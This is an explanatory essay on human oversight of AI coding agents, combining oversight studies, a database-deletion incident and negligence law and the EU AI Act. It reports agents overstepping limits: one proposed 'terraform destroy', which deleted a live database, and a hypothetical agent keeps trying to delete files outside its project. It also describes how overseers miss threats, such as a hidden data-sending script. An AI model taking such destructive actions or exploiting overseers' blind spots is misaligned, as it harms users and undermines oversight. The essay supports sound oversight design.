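# What a reasonable human overseer of an AI agent should be expected to notice

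## What an overseer of an AI agent does, and what "should have noticed" means

A human overseer of an AI agent approves, watches or reviews what the agent does, and has the power to stop or correct it. Software companies build this oversight into their products, and some laws require it. When an agent deletes a database or leaks a password, the overseer is often the easiest person to blame, and people tend to say the overseer should have noticed. Whether that is fair depends partly on how human attention works and partly on how much care others are entitled to demand.

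Suppose a programmer has given a coding agent a task. Partway through, the agent pauses, and a box on the screen shows the command `npm run analyze` with a choice to allow or refuse it. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". That script normally measures the size of the program's files, but this time it also sends the results to an outside web address. The programmer has a few seconds to decide, and the box shows only the command, not what the script does.

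The example comes from a browser game, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results. Players approved this command 64.7% of the time, the worst result for any of the game's 37 dangerous commands, even though a log just above the prompt displayed the script. They were playing against the clock, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a working programmer would approve such a command. It also doesn't settle whether the players were careless. When most people miss something, that is evidence that it was hard to notice, but it is also possible that most of them were careless.

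### The work of overseeing an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, gave the developers they recruited a definition that excludes tools that only complete a line of code as the programmer types. An overseer is a person who approves, watches or reviews an agent's actions and can stop or correct them. An approval prompt, like the box above, pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. Outside large organisations, the overseer is usually the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that this double role is awkward because the person who wants the task finished must also judge whether each step is safe.

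Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight work. The first is setting limits before the agent has a task. One developer kept updating a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, while another left every setting at its default. The second is joint planning, in which the developer and agent draft a plan and divide the job into pieces small enough to test separately. The third is live monitoring, in which the developer reads the agent's log as it runs and can interrupt it. The fourth, which the developers talked about most, is reviewing the work afterwards. One developer read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

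Live monitoring was rare among the developers interviewed. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning and relied instead on warning signs such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The interview questions covered oversight before, during and after the agent's work, so the fourfold division partly reflects how the questions were organized.

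Later surveys found more watching than the interviews had. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69.2% of the practitioners surveyed said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, while 52.3% said they check the result at the end. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. But respondents were describing their own habits, and someone can intervene "when needed" while barely watching, so the surveys and the interviews may disagree less than they appear to.

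An approval prompt requires a moment of live monitoring from someone who may otherwise be doing none. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 47.7% said they read these prompts carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. People who are careful in one form of oversight also don't seem to be much more careful in another. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. An employer can therefore infer little about how someone treats prompts from their reputation as a meticulous code reviewer.

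Approval prompts are also becoming less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated classifier would check each action by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use.

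### Four questions inside "should have noticed"

The phrase bundles together several claims that can come apart:

1. Was there a cue, that is, a piece of information available to the overseer that pointed to the danger?
2. Could this person have perceived it in the time available?
3. Did they know enough to understand it?
4. Could they have acted on it?

The questions follow the preconditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026): information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it, interpret it and then be capable of an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. If the answer to any of the four questions is no, the charge that the overseer should have noticed and stopped that action fails, though there may well be grounds for a different charge against them or somebody else.

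A real loss shows how the questions apply to different parts of a case. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using an agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published under the name alexeyondata, he had a new laptop and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no existing infrastructure and began building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the one that described the live platform. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to clean up, and Grigorev let it. The command deleted the live database,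 which held two and a half years of students' work, and Amazon's support staff needed about a day to restore it.

The cue was the unpacking of the archive. The proposed command contained no cue, because the same command would have removed only the duplicates before the swap. Approval systems often face this difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Grigorev writes that he did not notice the unpacking, which suggests that some trace of it appeared on his screen, though he does not describe what it looked like.

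A dispute would centre on perception. Grigorev was moving files between two computers and half-watching a website. He told an interviewer, in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he was running the agent with its permission checks off, so it didn't wait for approval. In Rootly's summary of the interview, he approved the fatal command, but in the transcript he says he saw it and didn't stop it. A prompt gives a person time to look before answering, while someone who has to interrupt may have only a second or two. But Grigorev had chosen the mode that removed that pause, so if he is at fault over perception, the fault probably lies in that earlier decision about limits.

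He knew enough. He teaches Terraform, and earlier that evening he had immediately thought the plan to create a hundred resources was wrong, because he expected five or six. Other overseers see everything but understand little of it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues started with no knowledge of the programming language Go and shipped a feature in it about a month later. The developer had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

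An overseer's knowledge also determines which cues appear. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, some never produced the evidence that would have, and some had the evidence and misread it. The second group doesn't fit a simple idea of a cue, because the relevant information would have existed only if they had run the right test. It seems reasonable to count information as available if an ordinary check, of a kind the job calls for, would have revealed it, since otherwise overseers could avoid blame by never checking.

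Grigorev could probably have acted, since he had interrupted Terraform earlier the same evening, although it had already created some resources by the time he did. Other overseers have less power than the screen implies. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) warns of "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. It also requires that overseers have fitting intentions. The four questions do not cover intentions, because a person who saw the danger, understood it and let it happen has done something worse than fail to notice.

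### Catches, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, as do Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The overseer sorts actions into dangerous and safe on imperfect evidence and can go wrong in two directions. A catch is a dangerous action that the overseer stops or flags, and a miss is one that gets through. A false alarm is a safe action that the overseer stops or flags. Prevalence is the share of reviewed actions that are in fact dangerous. Here is an invented overseer who reviews 1,000 actions at a prevalence of 2%:

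| | Stopped or flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 catches | 4 misses | 20 |
| Safe | 49 false alarms | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Only about a quarter of this person's stops concern a real danger, so over months they could learn that their suspicions are usually wrong. If 34% of cases were dangerous, as in the browser game, the same two rates would make 89% of stops correct.

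Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of an overseer when dangerous prompts are rare. If only 2% of permission prompts were dangerous, an overseer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time and catch nothing. A high approval rate is also weak evidence of rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but even a perfect overseer would approve 98% in this example.

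The catch rate can mislead too, because blocking everything raises it to 100%. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. How suspicious an overseer ought to be depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the overseer in the table became warier, catching 19 of the 20 dangerous actions but stopping 196 safe ones, there would be three fewer misses and 147 more false alarms. That trade is good only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models acting as overseers. Giving them a detailed record of the work eliminated their few misses, but it raised false alarms so much that it was worthwhile only where a miss was about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio looks easy to exceed when a miss would delete a production database,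 but not when it would delete a scratch file.

Two well-known weaknesses make people catch fewer problems. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on automated aids in aircraft cockpits. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias affects perception because people stop looking, and it affects understanding because they explain away what they do see.

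The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, prompted by the problems of wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours, and after the first half hour they missed more of its rare double jumps. An overseer may therefore miss a cue late in a shift that they would have perceived at the start, even with a normal effort.

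Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less the operator keeps the skill and awareness to take over when it fails. She called this an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents.

### One standard, three uses

Organisations use a standard of competence to select and train overseers, to design the system around them, and to assign blame when an overseer misses something. A single number may not suit all three uses.

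Suppose a deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use and assigns its overseers, tests candidates on simulated dangerous commands and accepts only those who catch 95%. This may be a sensible hiring bar. If it is too high, the deployer has to search longer or train candidates more. The test's content should depend on which kind of overseer the deployer wants. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures.

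The same 95% catch rate should worry a designer. If each catch is independent, a person with that rate has only a 36% chance of stopping all of 20 dangerous actions. People may also catch far fewer dangerous actions at work than on a test that tells them what to look for. Anthropic's paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what, caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A designer should plan for an overseer who is tired and misses things, and add backups or hard limits.

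A catch rate is no use for deciding blame. An overseer who misses one action in 20 has performed exactly as the hiring test predicted. Whether they are to blame for a particular miss depends on what cue they had and how many seconds they had to notice it, just as the legal standard of care depends on the circumstances. An overseer with a 99% record may still deserve blame for allowing a plain command to erase the whole disk. Missing a script buried three files away may be blameless, even for someone who would fail the hiring test.

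Sterz and colleagues tie these uses more closely together. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions, which would make the conditions for good design and for fair blame almost the same. These conditions are plausible, because a person without knowledge or control can neither prevent harm nor answer for it. But they come in degrees, and an overseer can have "sufficient" knowledge to be held responsible once, yet far less than a designer needs to rely on them a thousand times.

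Grigorev's response separated the uses of "should have noticed". His training made him as qualified an overseer as a small project could get, and he called the incident his fault. He then rebuilt the system assuming he would miss something again, with deletion protection and backups that a `terraform destroy` could not reach. He told Rootly that his remaining problem was overconfidence in his Terraform skills.

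## What negligence law expects a careful person to notice

Grigorev blamed himself for the deleted database. If one of his students sued him, a court would ask only whether he was negligent. Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Arguments about what someone should have noticed are nearly always about the standard of care.

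Judges have been deciding what a careful person should notice since at least the 1830s, in cases about hayricks, museum steps, cotton mills and tugboats. No court appears to have decided whether a person was negligent in approving an AI agent's action, so these cases apply to overseers only by analogy. Few individual overseers are likely to be sued, because agents that go wrong often destroy data or money without injuring anyone, and some American states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, as Selbst notes in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). The employer also usually has to pay when an employee is careless at work. But an employer deciding whether to blame an overseer for missing something can still borrow rules that judges have tested on many hard cases.

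### Ordinary attention, and whatever else the person knew

American courts often begin with the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 289 requires a person to recognise a risk that a reasonable person would recognise using normal attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgment. A person who has more of any of these than normal must use the extra too. Under Section 290, people must at least know how humans, animals, things and natural forces behave, so far as this is common knowledge in their community at the time, and the laws and customs likely to affect what others do.

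A person who did their best can still be negligent. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a farmer's hayrick caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he was liable only if he had failed to use his own best judgment. The judges rejected this because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". Inexperience is not much of a defence either. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. By analogy, the developer who shipped a feature in Go after a month of approving lines that "looked legit" could not defend a bad approval by saying they were new to Go.

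Section 290 is harder to apply to overseers because someone has to decide which community's knowledge counts. Most programmers know that a recursive delete command removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Many also know about prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or file gives an agent new instructions. Someone who uses an agent to book travel may know neither. It would be fairer to hold that person only to what the public knows, such as the fact that a payment may be hard to get back.

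The rule about superior knowledge matters more for experienced overseers. In *Hill v. Sparks* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1976), Sparks had several seasons' experience with earth-moving scrapers. At an equipment demonstration, he gave his sister a ride on one and told her to stand on the side ladder. The machine bounced over a mound of dirt, and she fell in front of a wheel and was killed. Sparks knew how rough these machines were, and that day he had heard her husband say that a boy on the ladder should get off because the boy could fall under the wheel. The court quoted section 289 and held that a jury could find Sparks negligent.

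Negligence law takes special skill into account only if the individual has it. In *Cervelli v. Graves* (1983), a cement truck hit a pickup on an icy highway. The truck driver had more than ten years' experience, but the trial judge told the jury that the reasonable person is not an "exceptionally skillful one". The Supreme Court of Wyoming ordered a new trial because the jury should have been free to consider his skill. But it refused to hold truck drivers as a class to a higher standard than other drivers.

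Two overseers could therefore approve the same command on the same screen, and only one of them might be negligent. A person who had already seen this agent delete things as a shortcut would have to remember it. Grigorev would have to use what he knows as a teacher of Terraform. The Restatement's commentary requires people to use superior abilities only in a way that is reasonable in the circumstances, so an expert doesn't have to give every prompt an expert's full analysis.

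### Specialists and their peers

English law has a separate test for people who exercise a special skill. In the 1950s, a doctor gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and Bolam suffered fractures. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the hospital won. A security engineer who approved an agent's change could use the same defence by showing that responsible security engineers would have approved it after a similar review.

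That defence has limits, because the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a court may reject a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis. Many developers skim approval prompts, but an expert witness would struggle to justify skimming changes to a live database.

The other limit, which is more important here, is that *Bolam* doesn't apply to questions of fact. In *Penney v. East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women who developed cancer after screeners reported their cervical smears as negative won their case. Expert witnesses disagreed about the slides. The English Court of Appeal approved a sequence of questions: what was there to see on the slide, could a screener using reasonable care have failed to see it, and could a competent screener who saw it have called the slide negative? The first is a question of fact, so a judge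 must answer it even if experts disagree.

These questions closely match the ones about cues, perception and understanding that make up "should have noticed". A screener's job is also more like an overseer's than a surgeon's is, since both screeners and overseers look through many normal items for a rare bad one. The screeners only had to send doubtful slides to someone more senior, not diagnose cancer themselves. An overseer who can easily refer a puzzling command to a colleague should probably meet a similar standard and treat doubt as a reason not to approve. An overseer with no colleague to ask is in a harder position.

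American courts have mostly declined to recognise a special tort of computer malpractice. They would probably hold a programmer to the ordinary standard of care and count any extra skill as one of the circumstances, much as with the truck driver in Wyoming.

### What was there to see, and for how long

Courts in many American states treat drivers as having seen whatever they would have seen by using their senses properly. Saying "I looked but I didn't see her" about a pedestrian in plain view is no defence, because the driver either didn't look or looked carelessly. The rule covers only what was visible in time to react, which excludes a child who suddenly runs out from between parked cars.

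For an overseer, the clearest equivalent is a dangerous command printed in the approval prompt. Someone who approves an instruction to erase the whole disk can't say they didn't see it. The browser game's `npm run analyze` command is less clear, because the harmful script was in a log just above the prompt. A court might say that overseers have to check the log as drivers have to check their mirrors, but mirrors show little except traffic, while an agent's log can run to thousands of mostly irrelevant lines. I expect the answer to depend on whether the overseer had reason to think the log mattered, and a command that only names a script gives some reason.

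How hard a person must look also depends on the stakes. The Supreme Court of Wyoming quoted an 1855 New York decision under which ordinary care may require almost the greatest vigilance a human can manage when carelessness would probably cause serious injury and the person has complete power to prevent it. An overseer who holds the only stop button for a dangerous machine is in nearly that position.

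Premises cases add a requirement about time. In *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a man slipped on the museum's front steps and, in mid-air, noticed a piece of white, waxy paper by his foot. Nobody had told the museum about the paper, so he relied on constructive notice, which treats people as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. New York courts apply this rule only if a defect was visible and apparent, and had existed long enough for employees to find and fix it. Nobody described the paper as dirty or worn, so it could have landed seconds earlier. The man had seen other papers on the steps about ten minutes before, but neither those papers nor the museum's general awareness of litter was enough to establish notice of the one by his foot. The state's highest court dismissed his claim, although a jury had found the museum liable.

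Claimants can prove indirectly how long a hazard was present. New York courts revived a claim about a patch of ice roughly eight feet by four because the temperature had been below freezing for at least two days. In another case, people had been tracking slush into a lobby for an hour and 45 minutes before a man fell near the elevators. The courts required the defendants to show that the slush had not been visible long enough for them to deal with it.

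Applied to AI agents, the rule in *Gordon* would protect an overseer who knew only that agents sometimes delete things, which is like knowing only that museum steps attract litter. It would also protect an overseer who had two seconds to spot a line in a moving log. It gives less protection to someone answering a prompt, because the prompt stays open until it is answered. If an employer expects 400 answers an hour, the overseer really is short of time, but the employer caused the shortage.

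Constructive notice fits dangers that last better than those that are over in a moment. A password that an agent has posted in a public repository stays there, like ice, until somebody finds it. Because a deletion happens so quickly, a court would need to ask how long the warning signs were visible beforehand. This should be easier to establish than how long a piece of paper had been lying on the ground, since agent logs usually carry timestamps. In Grigorev's case, a court would want to know what his screen showed when the archive was unpacked and how long it stayed visible.

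A deployer can have notice of a hazard that the individual overseer doesn't know about. New York courts treat an owner who knows of a specific recurring hazard and leaves it alone as having notice of each recurrence. By the same reasoning, a company that has seen its agent try five times to delete files outside the project folder, and has done nothing about it, has notice of the sixth attempt even if the person on duty has never heard of the problem.

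### When a warning sign requires more digging

Auditors are a useful comparison for someone overseeing a long run of agent work, because they check other people's accounts and can't examine every entry. In *Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), a mill's manager had exaggerated its stocks of cotton and yarn for years to make the company look profitable. The auditors accepted his certificates of the stock figures. They could have exposed him by comparing those figures with purchases and sales, but the English Court of Appeal held that they had not been negligent. Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". Auditors could believe trusted employees until something aroused suspicion, and then had to "probe it to the bottom".

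Under this test, an overseer could accept an agent's summary of its work as long as nothing looked wrong. The overseer's trust would have to rest on the agent's record at similar tasks, rather than on standing in the company, as it did with the mill's manager. Automation bias would not excuse ignoring contradictory evidence, because such evidence triggers the duty to investigate.

Investigating a suspicious sign requires more than asking the suspect about it. In *Re Thomas Gerrard & Son* (1967), auditors noticed altered dates on invoices. They asked the managing director, who was behind the fraud, and accepted his explanations. The judge held them liable and remarked that standards had become more exacting since 1896. An overseer who sees an odd command, asks the agent why it is needed and approves it after a fluent answer has done roughly what those auditors did. The overseer should check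 the file, account or server directly.

Company directors are one step further from the work. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the test for their liability grew out of the *Caremark* decision (1996). Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Lawyers call the warnings such a system produces red flags. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and that reports of contamination had reached managers but never the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

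These directors' duties are a weak analogy for the person at the approval screen, because breaching them requires bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness. The analogy is more useful for that person's managers. If overseers have nowhere to report an agent's near misses, senior managers who say they never heard of any are in a similar position to Blue Bell's board. If reports do reach those managers and show overseers approving commands faster than anyone could read them, that is a red flag.

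A driver must keep looking, while an auditor may relax until something seems odd. I think the driver's rule fits approval prompts better, since the system has paused for a person to look at one thing. The auditor's rule suits someone supervising hours of work that nobody could read in full. A deployer that wants an overseer to keep looking should not give them more work than anyone could read.

### How much checking is worth the cost

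None of these rules settles how much effort a careful person should put into looking. The best-known answer comes from a case about an absent barge attendant. In January 1944, a tug's crew working in New York harbour accidentally set loose the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The attendant, whose hours were apparently 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., had gone ashore the evening before.

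In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence. As Casebriefs summarises it, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, given how busy the wartime harbour was. He left open whether the same was true at night.

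Suppose an agent's overseer is a programmer whose time costs $90 an hour. Opening the script behind a command takes 30 seconds, which costs 75 cents. If one such command in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one causes a $20,000 loss, and checking the script would reveal half of the dangerous ones, then each check prevents an average loss of $1. That is more than the check costs, so skipping the check would be negligent.

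A ten-minute inspection that reveals every dangerous script costs $15. That is $14.25 more than the quick look, and it prevents only another $1 of expected loss, so the formula doesn't require it. If the command could instead destroy a customer database worth $2 million, the quick look prevents $100 of expected loss and the full inspection prevents another $100, so the overseer should do the full inspection. A single rule about how carefully to read prompts will therefore be wrong for many of them.

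The example leaves out false alarms, which belong in B because they stop safe work. It also treats each check in isolation, but two hundred quick looks take an hour and 40 minutes, and by the end the overseer is probably noticing less. The bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone knows P for a given agent and command. That may be why the formula often serves as a list of considerations. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, names the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in reasonable care, but doesn't require courts to multiply them.

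### When most people would have missed it

Players of the browser game usually approved the `npm run analyze` command. The classic case on common practice suggests that this would not be enough to excuse a real overseer who did the same.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey and lost two barges. A radio forecast that evening had predicted strong winds, but the crews didn't hear it because the only radios on board, the masters' own sets, weren't working. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held the tugs' owner liable, even though only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and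 that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

People often cite the case to show that "everybody does it" is no defence, but what the masters could see also matters. The Second Circuit found fault in sending them out without a cheap radio, which would have let them learn of the storm before they could see it. Masters of four other tows had heard an earlier, milder forecast, or something like it, and all had taken shelter. The court didn't blame the masters for failing to detect a storm in a clear sky. It also didn't second-guess their choice to press on once the gale had begun, because turning back was also dangerous and they had made no plain error.

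If most overseers approve a harmful script because the screen shows only its name, *The T.J. Hooper* counts first against whoever supplied the screen, since displaying the script would take little effort and some products may already do it. If the script was in full view and most overseers skimmed past it, the case counts against them, no matter how many did so. The miss rate could be the same in both situations, so it would be more useful to know how often people noticed the danger when they read what was in front of them.

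Negligence law does not require the impossible. CALI's *Negligence* reprints a case in which a water company escaped liability for a flood after the frost of 1855 damaged its equipment. The frost had gone deeper than it ordinarily does anywhere south of the polar regions, and no reasonable person could have guarded against it. An overseer would be in a similar position if an agent were attacked in a way nobody had seen before and the attack left no trace on the overseer's screen.

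Selbst draws on the legal scholar Mark Grady, who observed that negligence law demands perfect compliance. The reasonable person's attention never lapses, although every real person's does. In most activities this harshness is tolerable because lapses rarely hurt anyone. But watching a reliable machine makes lapses much more likely, and the watcher is there for the rare moments when a lapse would matter. Even if each cue is easy to see, nobody will see all of them over a long shift.

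Selbst describes two ways a court could respond, using the example of cars that drive themselves but return control to the driver when they can't handle a situation. The court could require extraordinary alertness of anyone who uses such a car, in which case fewer people would use one. Or it could hold that a reasonable person need not do what psychologists have found the average person can't, in which case more victims would go uncompensated. Selbst thinks either response is defensible and doesn't predict which one courts will choose.

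Courts could instead ask whether the overseer was careless in taking on the work, as they already do with drivers who fall asleep. A sleeping driver can't watch the road, but may have been negligent in setting off tired. An overseer may be blameless for missing a cue in the fourth hour and still have been careless in agreeing to watch eight agents at once. If the employer set the shift, the fault is more likely to be the employer's. This approach seems to me better than either of Selbst's options because it asks people to make a decision they are capable of making. It won't help a victim if the schedule was reasonable and the overseer simply missed something.

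### Whether AI breaks the standard

Selbst's other main argument is that users can't recognise some errors however hard they look. The article is about tools that advise people, such as diagnostic software. People can easily check AI systems that copy a human ability. Anyone can tell, for example, when a program has mistaken a bus for a crosswalk. But other systems find patterns that humans can't, and their users may be unable to tell an error from a discovery.

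One hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, probably because patients with asthma sought help sooner and got emergency treatment. A doctor shown this reasoning could see that it made no medical sense to treat asthma as protective, and might be negligent for following the model. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor wouldn't have known whether the link made sense. In such cases, Selbst argues, more care would not have prevented the harm. The law can hold the user liable regardless of fault or leave the victim without compensation, and neither is really negligence.

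Selbst's argument applies to only some of what agents do. A programmer who knows that a command will delete the live database can see the problem without superhuman insight. The programmer may not know what the command will do, but a better screen or a quick check can often help with that. The argument is stronger when overseers can't evaluate the agent's work, as when an agent redesigns a chemical process for a manager who knows no chemistry. The argument about attention applies in both cases.

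Selbst also concedes the law may adapt. Staff at Duke's hospitals who used an AI tool for detecting sepsis developed new intuitions about the tool over time, and the law could come to expect a reasonable user to have them. People who work with agents every day are probably also learning how the agents tend to behave, though a new model can make that knowledge out of date.

Other scholars think negligence law can already cope, and Abungu (2026) summarises several of them in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Maarten Herbosch argues that a developer or user can still be liable if the general category of harm was foreseeable, even if the way the AI caused it was a surprise. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable on a similar basis. Abungu also argues for siding with victims, because developers choose to build opaque systems for their better performance and so shouldn't escape liability by saying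 that nobody could have predicted the result. Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury and is aimed at developers.

These replies do more to save the victim's claim than to clarify the overseer's duty. It is foreseeable that a coding agent will one day delete something important, which is a good reason to keep backups. But knowing this doesn't help the person at the prompt decide which of today's commands to refuse. *Gordon* made the same distinction between general awareness of litter and notice of a particular piece of paper.

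A more direct proposal comes from Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, who applies the Hand formula to overseers. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, then checking its answers is beyond any doctor, and the burden of that precaution approaches infinity. Blaming the doctor makes no sense. Htin would put enforceable duties on the organisations around them:

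- Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities. Htin's examples include making judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, and training staff on what the system looks like when it fails.
- Developers would have to show that people can oversee their product. If it caused a harm nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
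- Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures, so that a danger which was unforeseeable last year becomes one that everybody is expected to know about.

The deployer's duties are the most convincing part, and they need little new law. They apply *The T.J. Hooper* to approval screens and training. The developer's duties are more doubtful. Htin would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. The other side could still rebut that evidence, but an industry that helps write the standards would gain some power to set its own tests, which Hand refused to allow. A developer could also complete all the paperwork and ship a prompt that hides the script.

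Selbst raises a different objection to moving liability away from users. If all responsibility passes to the manufacturer, a professional can escape a duty of care by buying a more advanced computer. Htin's plan avoids this as long as the overseer keeps some duty. I think that duty should cover at least what was plainly visible, what the overseer already knew, and any warning sign they chose not to follow up.

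Recent cases have mostly concerned companies and product design. Abungu cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Florida, as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products. That case was about a chatbot and involved no overseer. The same year, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who was using its Autopilot. In 2024, the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI, and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, is leading the drafting. The project's work will not bind courts, but judges may still quote it, as judges in Missouri and Wyoming quoted section 289, which was not binding either.

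## What statutes and technical standards require of human overseers

Negligence courts decide after harm has occurred what an overseer should have noticed, but legislators and standards bodies have tried to settle this in advance for hiring software, credit scoring, gig-work platforms and cars. Their rules require some mixture of four things: presence (a person is there), authority (that person can change the outcome), knowledge (they understand what they are looking at) and detection (they notice when something is wrong). An inspector can largely check the first three from a staff list, training records and the product's controls, but checking detection requires an experiment, which the rules rarely demand.

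### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act enables an overseer to do

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of education and medicine. Article 14 requires providers, the Act's name for developers, to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The fourth paragraph, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers "as appropriate and proportionate":

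- **(a)** To "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and "duly monitor its operation". This tests knowledge, and it is the only item that mentions detection. Overseers monitor "in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", so detection is the purpose of the monitoring, and the item does not require anyone to achieve it.
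- **(b)** To "remain aware of" automation bias. This is also a test of knowledge. A person can pass a quiz on automation bias in the morning and approve a bad command in the afternoon.
- **(c)** To "correctly interpret" the output. This comes closest to a test of performance, because an examiner can compare an interpretation with the right answer. But it covers only what the system puts out. An overseer could interpret `npm run analyze` correctly, as an instruction to run a stored script, without knowing what the script does.
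- **(d)** To decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This tests authority.
- **(e)** To intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This also tests authority, and the last four words matter a great deal for agents. Grigorev's interruption of Terraform, for instance, left duplicate resources behind.

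All five items are duties of the provider. An overseer who misses an anomaly has not broken Article 14, though the provider may have if the screen made the anomaly impossible to see. In its non-binding guide to the article, Spain's AI supervisory agency reads item (b) as a reminder that final responsibility for a decision rests with the people who use the system (AESIA, 2025). But item (b) does not assign responsibility, so an employer who wants to discipline an overseer would need some other basis.

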